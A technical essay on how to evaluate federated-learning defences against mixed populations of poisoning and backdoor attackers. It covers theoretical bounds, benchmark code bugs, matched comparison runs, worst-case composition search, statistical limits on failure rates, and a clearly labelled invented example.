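$$|V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{seen}}|\le\frac{2\eta G^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert d_{\text{new}}-d_i\rVert+\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\lVert d_{\text{new}}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i\Big\rVert$$

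Each $d$ gives the probabilities of everything that can happen in a run of $H$ rounds under one attack, leaving out the defender's own choices. $G$ limits how sharply the reward can change with the policy, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The distance between two distributions is their total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

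The defence will do about as well on a new attack as on the old ones if the new attack is close to them. But two attacks that never send exactly the same update are at a distance of 1, even if one is only a slightly stronger version of the other. The bound multiplies the second distance by the largest total reward possible when each round's reward is at most 1. At a distance of 1, it therefore guarantees nothing, because it allows performance to fall from the best possible to the worst.

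Random variation in the updates makes the distributions overlap, but small differences add up over a run. Suppose two attacks differ in one measurement by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the rounds are independent. The distance between their distributions is 0.08 after one round, 0.84 after 200 and 0.97 after 500. The simulated runs lasted 200 rounds on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10.

The bound is also of little use for mixed populations. The average of the $d_i$ in the last term describes an attacker who picks one known attack at random and uses it for the whole run. If clients use several known attacks in the same run, they produce a different distribution, which may be far from that average. Because the bound treats each attack as fixed, it does not cover an attacker who responds to the defence.

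Evaluators therefore need a practical way to measure how close attacks are to each other. They can compare attacks by the traces they leave in updates, the trigger and target label, the number of clients and the timing, then check whether the defence gets worse as these differences grow. Leaving one attack out of pre-training tests this only if the remaining attacks include no near copy of it.

### Costs and assumptions

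The server needs a small set of trusted data that resembles what clients hold. Li and colleagues used 100 images for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, under an untargeted attack, accuracy fell from 89.5% with 100 images to 85.5% with 60 and 69.0% with 20, a set that was missing two of the ten digits. Biased data had a similar effect, lowering accuracy to 75.7% in the worst case they tried.

The server trains a generative model on these images to produce enough data for a simulated system. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) suggests a way to avoid relying on trusted data. Its defence, SafeFL, records the global model over the first rounds and generates synthetic data from that record. This might not work if malicious clients attack during those rounds.

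Reconstructing images from clients' updates gave better results against unknown triggers, but it is harder to justify. Although Li and colleagues blur the images to protect privacy, a server that reconstructs 32 images per round is still carrying out a known privacy attack on its own clients.

Pre-training also takes a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10, it runs 100 iterations of ten attacks, each lasting 500 rounds, for a total of 500,000 simulated rounds, compared with 1,000 real ones. Li and colleagues reduce the computation by simulating ten clients instead of 100. A change to the model or the data would presumably require new pre-training.

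The defender must also guess the worst case. Li and colleagues tested their defence when the server has only a rough idea of the share of participants that are malicious. They pre-trained it on shares from 5% to 50% and tested it at 20%, 30% and 40%, where it was more accurate than competing defences. All three values were among those used in pre-training, so the test does not show what happens if the guess is wrong.

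Even a perfect policy cannot outperform the best settings of the methods it controls. Dao and colleagues found that no robust aggregation rule in their benchmark reliably stopped attacks that optimise their triggers. The meta-Stackelberg defence would therefore probably have to rely on its final repair to counter them.

The attacker in the tests was also weaker than the one in the theory. The learned backdoor attacker trained against the policy from before real training, whereas the equilibrium assumes a best response to the adjusted policy. Fenaux and colleagues recommend testing against an attacker with full information, because a defence that withstands it should also withstand less informed ones. For this defence, that attacker would have to know how the server adjusts its policy and be able to influence the adjustment.

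### Later defences that learn

No one seems to have independently tested the meta-Stackelberg defence. Later work has developed related ideas but tested them against fewer kinds of attack.

*FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) uses no pre-training. Each round, the server chooses plain averaging, median or Krum based on how much the updates vary in length, how well their directions agree and how long the average update is. It learns from the change in accuracy on a small validation set, minus a penalty for computation. It therefore needs no list of training attacks, but, like Hybrid-R, it could choose a rule that admits a backdoor. Both attacks in the tests were untargeted.

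*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) tests a defence against backdoors. The server keeps a trust score for each client and learns when to raise or lower it from the direction and length of the client's update and its effect on validation accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, accuracy was 61.5% and the attack success rate was still 41.4%. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate malicious clients from honest ones, was 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. With strongly non-IID data, attack success rose to 61.1%. A defence that tracks clients over time would suit a test with the null strategy, but this one's scores would first have to identify clients that attack all the time.

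Two papers continue the game-theoretic approach. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) lets the attacker choose whether to attack and the defender choose whether to defend. It covers attackers who hold back, but not attackers who use different methods. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) combines a Bayesian Stackelberg game with reinforcement learning in a defence that keeps updating its estimate of which kind of attacker it faces. The paper deals with power systems, so it provides no evidence about federated learning, but a similar estimate could help a server whose attackers change strategy after the adjustment period.

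Newer learned attackers would make useful tests for these defences. *POLAR* (2025) presents one and criticises earlier ones, including that of Li, Wu and colleagues, for requiring a lot of computation. None of the defences described here trained on the *POLAR* attacker, so an evaluator could use it as an unseen attack without repeating any pre-training.

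## Designing and reporting the evaluation

A defence against attackers who mix strategies needs several kinds of test, and their order matters. For example, if a backdoor fails as part of a mixture, the evaluator can credit the defence only after showing that the backdoor works when no defence is used.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About 30% of the papers tested only on the MNIST handwritten digits, where models resist attack unusually well, and 40% used simple attacks. Either choice can make a weak defence look strong.

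### State the claim

The claim that a defence resists mixed attackers is testable only if it specifies the number of clients, how many take part in each round, the largest share of clients that may be malicious, the attack strategies, how clients draw them, and how the data are divided. It also needs a definition of a failed run and an acceptable proportion of failed runs.

The evaluator has to define failure before starting the runs, because the choice of limit on the attack success rate can decide the result. With several backdoors, the safest rule is that a run fails if the success rate of any one of them exceeds the limit. An evaluator who wants to change the limit after seeing the results should start again with new runs.

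The claim should also be limited to the kind of system tested. Khan and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems, in which the server picks a tiny fraction of thousands to billions of devices each round, from cross-silo systems, in which up to about 100 organisations all take part. A test with 20 clients that participate in every round is reasonable evidence of how a defence would perform for a group of hospitals, but weak evidence of how it would perform on a network of phones.

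### Check the code and the attacks

Dao and colleagues reviewed the published code of several attacks and found bugs that inflated the attacks' reported performance. Most attacks added the trigger after the program had normalised the image (rescaled its pixel values), although a real attacker can change only the original image. The code for A3FL allowed pixel values from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues considered only 0 to 1 possible, and the attack became much weaker when they corrected the range. The right range depends on the type of normalisation, so evaluators should work it out for their own code. The Neurotoxin tests measured the backdoor on the same data used to train it. The code for 3DFed contained a faulty copy of the defence DeepSight that was much worse at detecting malicious updates than a correct version.

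In a mixture, such a bug can distort the results for every attack, because the attack it inflates may also mask the others or weaken their backdoors.

The evaluator should also try every trigger on a model that nobody has attacked. IBA, an attack that trains a network to generate its trigger, had a success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any malicious client sent a poisoned update because, as Dao and colleagues explain, the trigger alone was enough to fool a clean model. Even if a defence rejected every malicious update, the attack could still succeed up to 60% of the time, so the evaluator should report the success rate on the clean model beside the rate under attack.

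Benchmarks save work, but evaluators will probably have to build the mixed runs themselves. BackFed (Dao and colleagues) has 14 attacks and 17 defences. *BackDFL* has six backdoor attacks, five untargeted attacks and 14 defences, and can simulate systems with or without a server. Both papers describe experiments with one attack per run. FLPoison (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 15 attacks and 17 defences. Some of its attacks are labelled "hybrid" because each combines poisoned data with manipulated training, not because they involve a mixed population of attackers.

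BackFed looks fairly easy to extend, because each attack that manipulates training has its own type of malicious client. The evaluator would need to add a list that assigns a type to each malicious client. However, all malicious clients share one store for synchronising resources, so two attacks might overwrite each other's triggers. To check the new code, the evaluator can use it to assign the same attack to every malicious client. With the same seed, the result should match the benchmark's ordinary run.

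A server deadline can also change the mixture of strategies. Dao and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks need so much training time that a deadline could exclude them. If the server drops late clients, the evaluator should record the mixture among the updates that arrived as well as the mixture that the clients drew.

### Tune on named attacks, then freeze every setting

The evaluator names the attacks used for tuning, tunes the defence on them, then records all the settings and keeps them fixed. Tuning should use different random seeds from the final tests, because otherwise the defence may suit only one split of the data.

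Some settings are easy to overlook, such as the number of attackers the defence assumes. Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum the true number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. Its false positive rate in rounds without attackers was therefore bound to be zero.

A defence's results can also depend on the information it starts with. The main tests in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* gave FedMAST a record of 50 attack-free rounds. In another test, FedMAST had no such record and the attack began in round 1. FedMAST accepted the malicious updates in its two warm-up rounds, and the attack success rate reached about 20%. It then rejected all 98 later malicious updates.

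At least one attack must have had no influence on the defence's design or tuning. FedMAST, for example, measures gradual drift in the spectrum of a client's updates, a feature designed with attacks like LGA in mind. LGA aligns each layer of a malicious update with honest updates. Without the drift measure, FedMAST caught only about 30% of LGA's updates. LGA therefore cannot serve as a held-out attack for FedMAST, even if nobody used it to set a threshold.

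An evaluation also needs to fix and report the honest clients' settings. In a test on traffic signs, *BackDFL*'s own defence, ABALANCE, held the attack success rate to 7.4% when clients trained on the default batches of 32 images. With batches of 16, the rate was 57.6%, close to the 61.2% without a defence. Batches of 48 and 64 gave 22.9% and 10.3%. The rates follow no steady trend, so some of the variation may be chance, but testing only the default setting would have been misleading.

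Honest clients' training settings also affect the undefended runs. Lachnit and Karame shortened the time A3FL's backdoor survived after the attack by up to 98.6% just by choosing better settings for honest clients, though accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. If the undefended runs use poor settings, the defence may get credit for solving a problem that better training would have prevented.

### Run the defence with no attackers

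Runs without attackers show what the defence costs when there is nothing to detect. Dao and colleagues measured the share of honest updates that six detectors rejected in attack-free rounds:

| Detector | Honest updates rejected | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum (given the number of attackers) | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 74.1% |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 73.7% |
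| FLAME | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 61.3% |

Runs under attack cannot replace this test. Against a distributed backdoor, FedMAST rejected 4.23% of honest updates over the whole run, but only 1.14% of the rounds under attack contained any error. Most of the false positives must therefore have occurred before the attack began. An evaluator who looked only at the rounds under attack would have concluded that FedMAST hardly ever rejects honest clients.

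### Run each strategy alone, then in pairs

The evaluator next runs each strategy alone under the defence, with the full number of attackers and with the smaller numbers that will occur in mixtures, to see how the result depends on the number of attackers. The attack success rate under FedMAST was slightly above 1% with one or two LGA clients among the ten in each round, 3.1% with three and 8.2% with five. If a defence does worse against two attackers than against eight, it probably has trouble recognising small groups, and this weakness is likely to show up against mixtures.

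Testing starts with pairs of attacks because the cause of a failure is easier to find with two attacks than with more. With $k$ attacks there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. If there are too many to run, the evaluator can start with pairs whose attacks leave different traces. For FedMAST, LGA and 3DFed would be a good pair. The drift measure flagged 89% of LGA's updates, while each of the other three main measures flagged less than 2%. With 3DFed, those three flagged every update and the drift measure flagged none. FedMAST catches both attacks when each runs alone, so running them together would show whether one disturbs the measurements that expose the other.

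To attribute a failure to mixing, the evaluator needs two matched comparisons. Suppose a mixture has four clients planting backdoor A, four planting backdoor B and twelve honest clients:

| Run | A | B | Honest | What stays the same as in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 4 | 4 | 12 | |
| Same number of attackers | 8 | 0 | 12 | The total number of attackers |
| Same number using A | 4 | 0 | 16 | The number of clients planting A |

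If backdoor A succeeds in the mixture but fails in both of the other runs, the presence of B must matter, because neither the number of attackers nor the number of clients planting A can explain the difference. Lian and colleagues similarly separated the effect of splitting a trigger from that of adding attackers in distributed backdoors. The evaluator also needs to run the same mixture without a defence, since the backdoors may weaken each other.

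All these runs should use the same seeds, data and clients. If the runs use different clients for backdoor A, a difference in the clients' data may look like an effect of mixing.

### Draw mixtures at random

Drawing strategies at random lets the evaluator estimate how often the defence fails across the range of mixtures in the claim. In each run, every malicious client draws an attack or the null strategy, and the evaluator records the result. Counting how often each strategy is drawn can reveal bugs. With eight malicious clients, four equally likely strategies and 60 runs, each strategy should come up about 120 times. A count far outside 100 to 140 suggests a mistake in the code.

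The null strategy lowers the number of attackers and makes it vary between draws. With eight clients, each with a one-in-four chance of holding back, an average of six attack, but seven or eight attack in 37% of draws. A defence that fails whenever at least seven clients attack, whatever their methods, would fail in 37% of the random draws but never in comparison runs with exactly six attackers. The evaluator might then wrongly blame the mixture of methods. Each random draw therefore needs its own comparison run in which the same clients attack, all with one method. If clients draw again every round, the number of attackers has to match in every round.

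The evaluator must decide how to classify an honest update from a malicious client. Counting it as honest works well for detectors that judge each round separately, but less well for detectors that keep records. If a client attacked in round 10 and the detector rejects its honest update in round 11, the detector may be working as intended. It is best to put these null updates in a separate category and report how often the detector rejects them before and after the client's first attack. Rejections before the first attack are false positives for either kind of detector.

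FedMAST measures each client's drift as a moving average over the client's appearances, and it can flag a client only after five appearances. A client that attacks half the time would presumably get a lower score than one that always attacks, and might stay below the threshold.

### Search for the worst composition

Random draws may miss the worst composition, so the evaluator also has to search for it. Eight attackers can divide among two attacks in nine ways, among three in 45 and among four in 165. An evaluator can try all 45, but 165 may be too many. The evaluator can instead search from two starting points, an even split and a single extreme attacker among milder ones, switching one client at a time and keeping each change that makes the result worse. The search should look for a high attack success rate on some backdoor, since low recall does not always lead to harm.

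The worst of many noisy results is usually partly due to chance. If all 45 compositions have a true failure rate of 5% and the evaluator runs each one twice, about four will fail at least once by chance. The evaluator should run the worst candidates again with new seeds and report only the new results. If the search finds nothing as bad as the worst random draw, it was probably not thorough enough.

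### Repeat with uneven data and the held-out attack

Researchers often create non-IID data with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly each class is divided among clients. Lower values make the data more uneven. Dao and colleagues found that published studies use values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the term "non-IID" alone doesn't specify how uneven the data are.

Uneven data can undo a defence completely. *BackDFL* ran three attacks on traffic signs in networks without a server, with 15% of clients malicious. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for the worst-affected honest client:

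| Defence | Neurotoxin, IID | Neurotoxin, non-IID | A3FL, IID | A3FL, non-IID | IBA, IID | IBA, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 6.0 | 77.3 | 4.9 | 85.1 | 4.6 | 84.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.0 | 11.5 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 66.7 | 66.4 |

Multi-Krum looks like the better defence against all three attacks on IID data, but it is the worse one on non-IID data. The evaluator should therefore repeat at least the attack-free runs, the single attacks and the worst composition on non-IID data.

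The evaluator runs the held-out attack through the same tests as the others, alone and in mixtures. If the defence does just as well against it as against the tuning attacks, the evaluator should check that the held-out attack leaves different traces from them and succeeds when there is no defence. The held-out attack should also be strong, like the adapted attacks that Fenaux and colleagues used to break most of the defences they tested. If the evaluator changes the defence after seeing the results, the held-out attack becomes a tuning attack, and the next version of the defence needs a new held-out attack.

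### Measures and what averages hide

The evaluator should report each backdoor's success rate separately, giving both its average and its peak over time. Dao and colleagues tested a defence called robust learning rate, which can reverse the direction of changes that clients disagree on. Against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack. But it peaked at 100% during the attack or the 300 rounds after it, and a model deployed at that peak would have contained a working backdoor.

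Recall means little without the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator had a recall of 100% against a distributed backdoor, but only 13.7% of the updates it rejected were malicious. With ten malicious clients among 100 and ten clients drawn per round, that share would be about 15% for a detector that rejected every update in the attacked rounds.

An evaluator can also average recall in two ways, over all malicious updates or over rounds. If a detector catches all nine attackers in one round and misses the only attacker in the next, its recall is 90% over updates but 50% over rounds. The evaluator should say which figure they report, give it for each strategy, and leave out rounds in which nobody attacked.

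Even with both recall and the false positive rate, it is hard to tell how often the detector gets a whole round right. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* therefore also gives the share of attacked rounds in which FedMAST made no error at all, meaning that it rejected every malicious update and no honest one. It also gives the share in which FedMAST caught no attacker. All figures in the table are percentages:

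| Attack | Recall | Honest updates rejected (whole run) | Rounds without error | Rounds with no attacker caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGA | 92.27 | 23.75 | 9.39 | 2.76 |
| BC-Layers (changes a few critical layers) | 100.00 | 15.44 | 18.00 | 0.00 |
| Neurotoxin | 100.00 | 10.44 | 32.50 | 0.00 |
| Distributed backdoor | 100.00 | 4.23 | 98.86 | 0.00 |

LGA attacked in 181 rounds with three clients each time, so a recall of 92.27% means that FedMAST accepted 42 of 543 malicious updates. Yet FedMAST classified every client correctly in only 17 of the 181 rounds, mostly because of false positives. If it rejects each of seven honest clients independently with a probability of 23.75%, it accepts all seven in only 15% of rounds. Of the 42 missed updates, 15 came from five rounds in which FedMAST missed all three malicious clients.

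The backdoor still failed, with a success rate of 1.6%, so the low share of error-free rounds is mainly evidence of harm to honest clients. Filtering may not be the only reason the backdoor failed, because FedMAST uses the median instead of the average when a round looks suspicious, and it did so in 98% of the rounds under LGA. A run with the median alone would show how much the filter added.

### How many runs are enough

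A defence that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a defence has no failures in $n$ independent runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ when $n$ is large. The bound is 63% for three runs, a common number in this field, about 14% for 20 runs and about 5% for 60. A single failure in 20 runs raises the bound from 14% to 22%.

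These limits apply only to the mixtures and settings that the runs sampled. A composition with a 1% chance of being drawn will be missing from 60 random draws 55% of the time, so random draws cannot replace the search.

The runs also have to be independent, so each needs a new division of the data, a new starting model and a new draw of strategies. Rounds within a run do not count as separate runs, because each round starts from the model produced by the previous one. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* reports accuracy and attack success with a standard deviation, but this measures variation over the last 100 rounds of a run rather than between runs. FedMAST's recall against LGA was 92.27% in the main run and 99.67% in a separate test of its components. With so few runs, it is impossible to tell whether the difference comes from chance or from the set-up.

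Comparing a mixture with its matched run takes fewer runs if both use the same seeds, because the evaluator can then compare them pair by pair. Pairs in which both runs pass or both fail provide no evidence of a difference. If the mixture fails and the matched run passes in six pairs, and the reverse never happens, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 3%. With five such pairs, the p-value is 6%.

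### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Twenty hospitals train an image classifier together, and all of them take part in every round. Up to eight may be malicious. At the start of a run, each malicious hospital draws the null strategy or one of three backdoor attacks, with equal probability. The "patch" attack uses a small square as its trigger, the "layer" attack changes only one layer of the network, and the "blend" attack spreads a faint pattern over the image. Each attack has its own target label.

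The evaluator claims that a filter keeps every backdoor's success rate below 20% over the last 30 rounds in at least 95% of runs, and rejects at most 5% of honest updates. They tune the filter on the patch and layer attacks and hold out the blend attack. Without the filter, each backdoor succeeds more than 60% of the time, alone and in the most important mixtures.

The search covers the 39 compositions of eight attackers that the other tests leave out, with two runs each. It finds that the worst composition has seven patch attackers and one layer attacker. The evaluator runs this composition again with new seeds and obtains the following results:

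| Test | Clients attacking | Failed runs | Mean success of the strongest backdoor | Recall: patch / layer / blend | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | – | – | – | 4% |
| Patch alone | 8 | 0 of 20 | 2% | 98% / – / – | 3% |
| Layer alone | 8 | 0 of 20 | 1% | – / 100% / – | 2% |
| Blend alone (held out) | 8 | 1 of 20 | 7% | – / – / 91% | 4% |
| Patch and layer, four each | 8 | 0 of 20 | 3% | 96% / 100% / – | 3% |
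| Patch and blend, four each | 8 | 0 of 20 | 5% | 97% / – / 90% | 4% |
| Layer and blend, four each | 8 | 1 of 20 | 6% | – / 100% / 88% | 4% |
| Random draws | 6 on average | 3 of 60 | 7% | 88% / 99% / 90% | 4% |
| Worst composition: seven patch, one layer | 8 | 18 of 20 | 71% | 12% / 100% / – | 3% |
| Same, with an honest client replacing the layer attacker | 7 | 0 of 20 | 2% | 98% / – / – | 3% |
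| No attack, non-IID data | 0 | – | – | – | 17% |
| Patch alone, non-IID data | 8 | 2 of 20 | 9% | 89% / – / – | 15% |

If the evaluator had reported only averages from the random draws, the filter would have looked good, with a recall of about 92% and a mean attack success rate of 7%. Exactly 95% of the 60 draws passed, but three failures in 60 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%, so the results do not establish the claim.

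The recorded compositions help explain the failures. All three failed draws had exactly one layer attacker and at least four patch attackers. In the worst composition, the filter caught the layer attacker every time but missed nearly all the patch attackers. It caught the patch attackers again when an honest client replaced the layer attacker, and also when all eight clients used the patch attack, which suggests that the layer attacker had masked them. A random draw would produce seven patch attackers and one layer attacker only about once in 8,192 runs, but an attacker who knew the filter could choose that composition every time.

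The filter also exceeds its target false-positive rate on non-IID data, where it rejects 17% of honest updates even without an attack. The result for the held-out attack is inconclusive, because one failure in 20 runs is consistent with a true failure rate well above 5%.

The example takes 358 runs with the filter, including 78 for the search, plus the undefended runs. A 200-round run with FedMAST took about 107 minutes, so 358 runs at that speed would keep one machine busy for almost 27 days. Starting every run from the same trained model would save time, but the runs would share any peculiarities of that model. Using several starting models is a reasonable compromise. An evaluator with less computing time should reduce the number of attacks before dropping any matched comparisons, because without those comparisons they could not tell whether the layer attacker was causing the failures.

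The evaluator should publish the code, the frozen settings, the seeds, the composition of every run and the results of failed runs. They could then report that the filter stopped eight identical patch attackers in all 20 runs and eight identical layer attackers in all 20 runs, but that a single layer attacker was enough to let the patch backdoor through.
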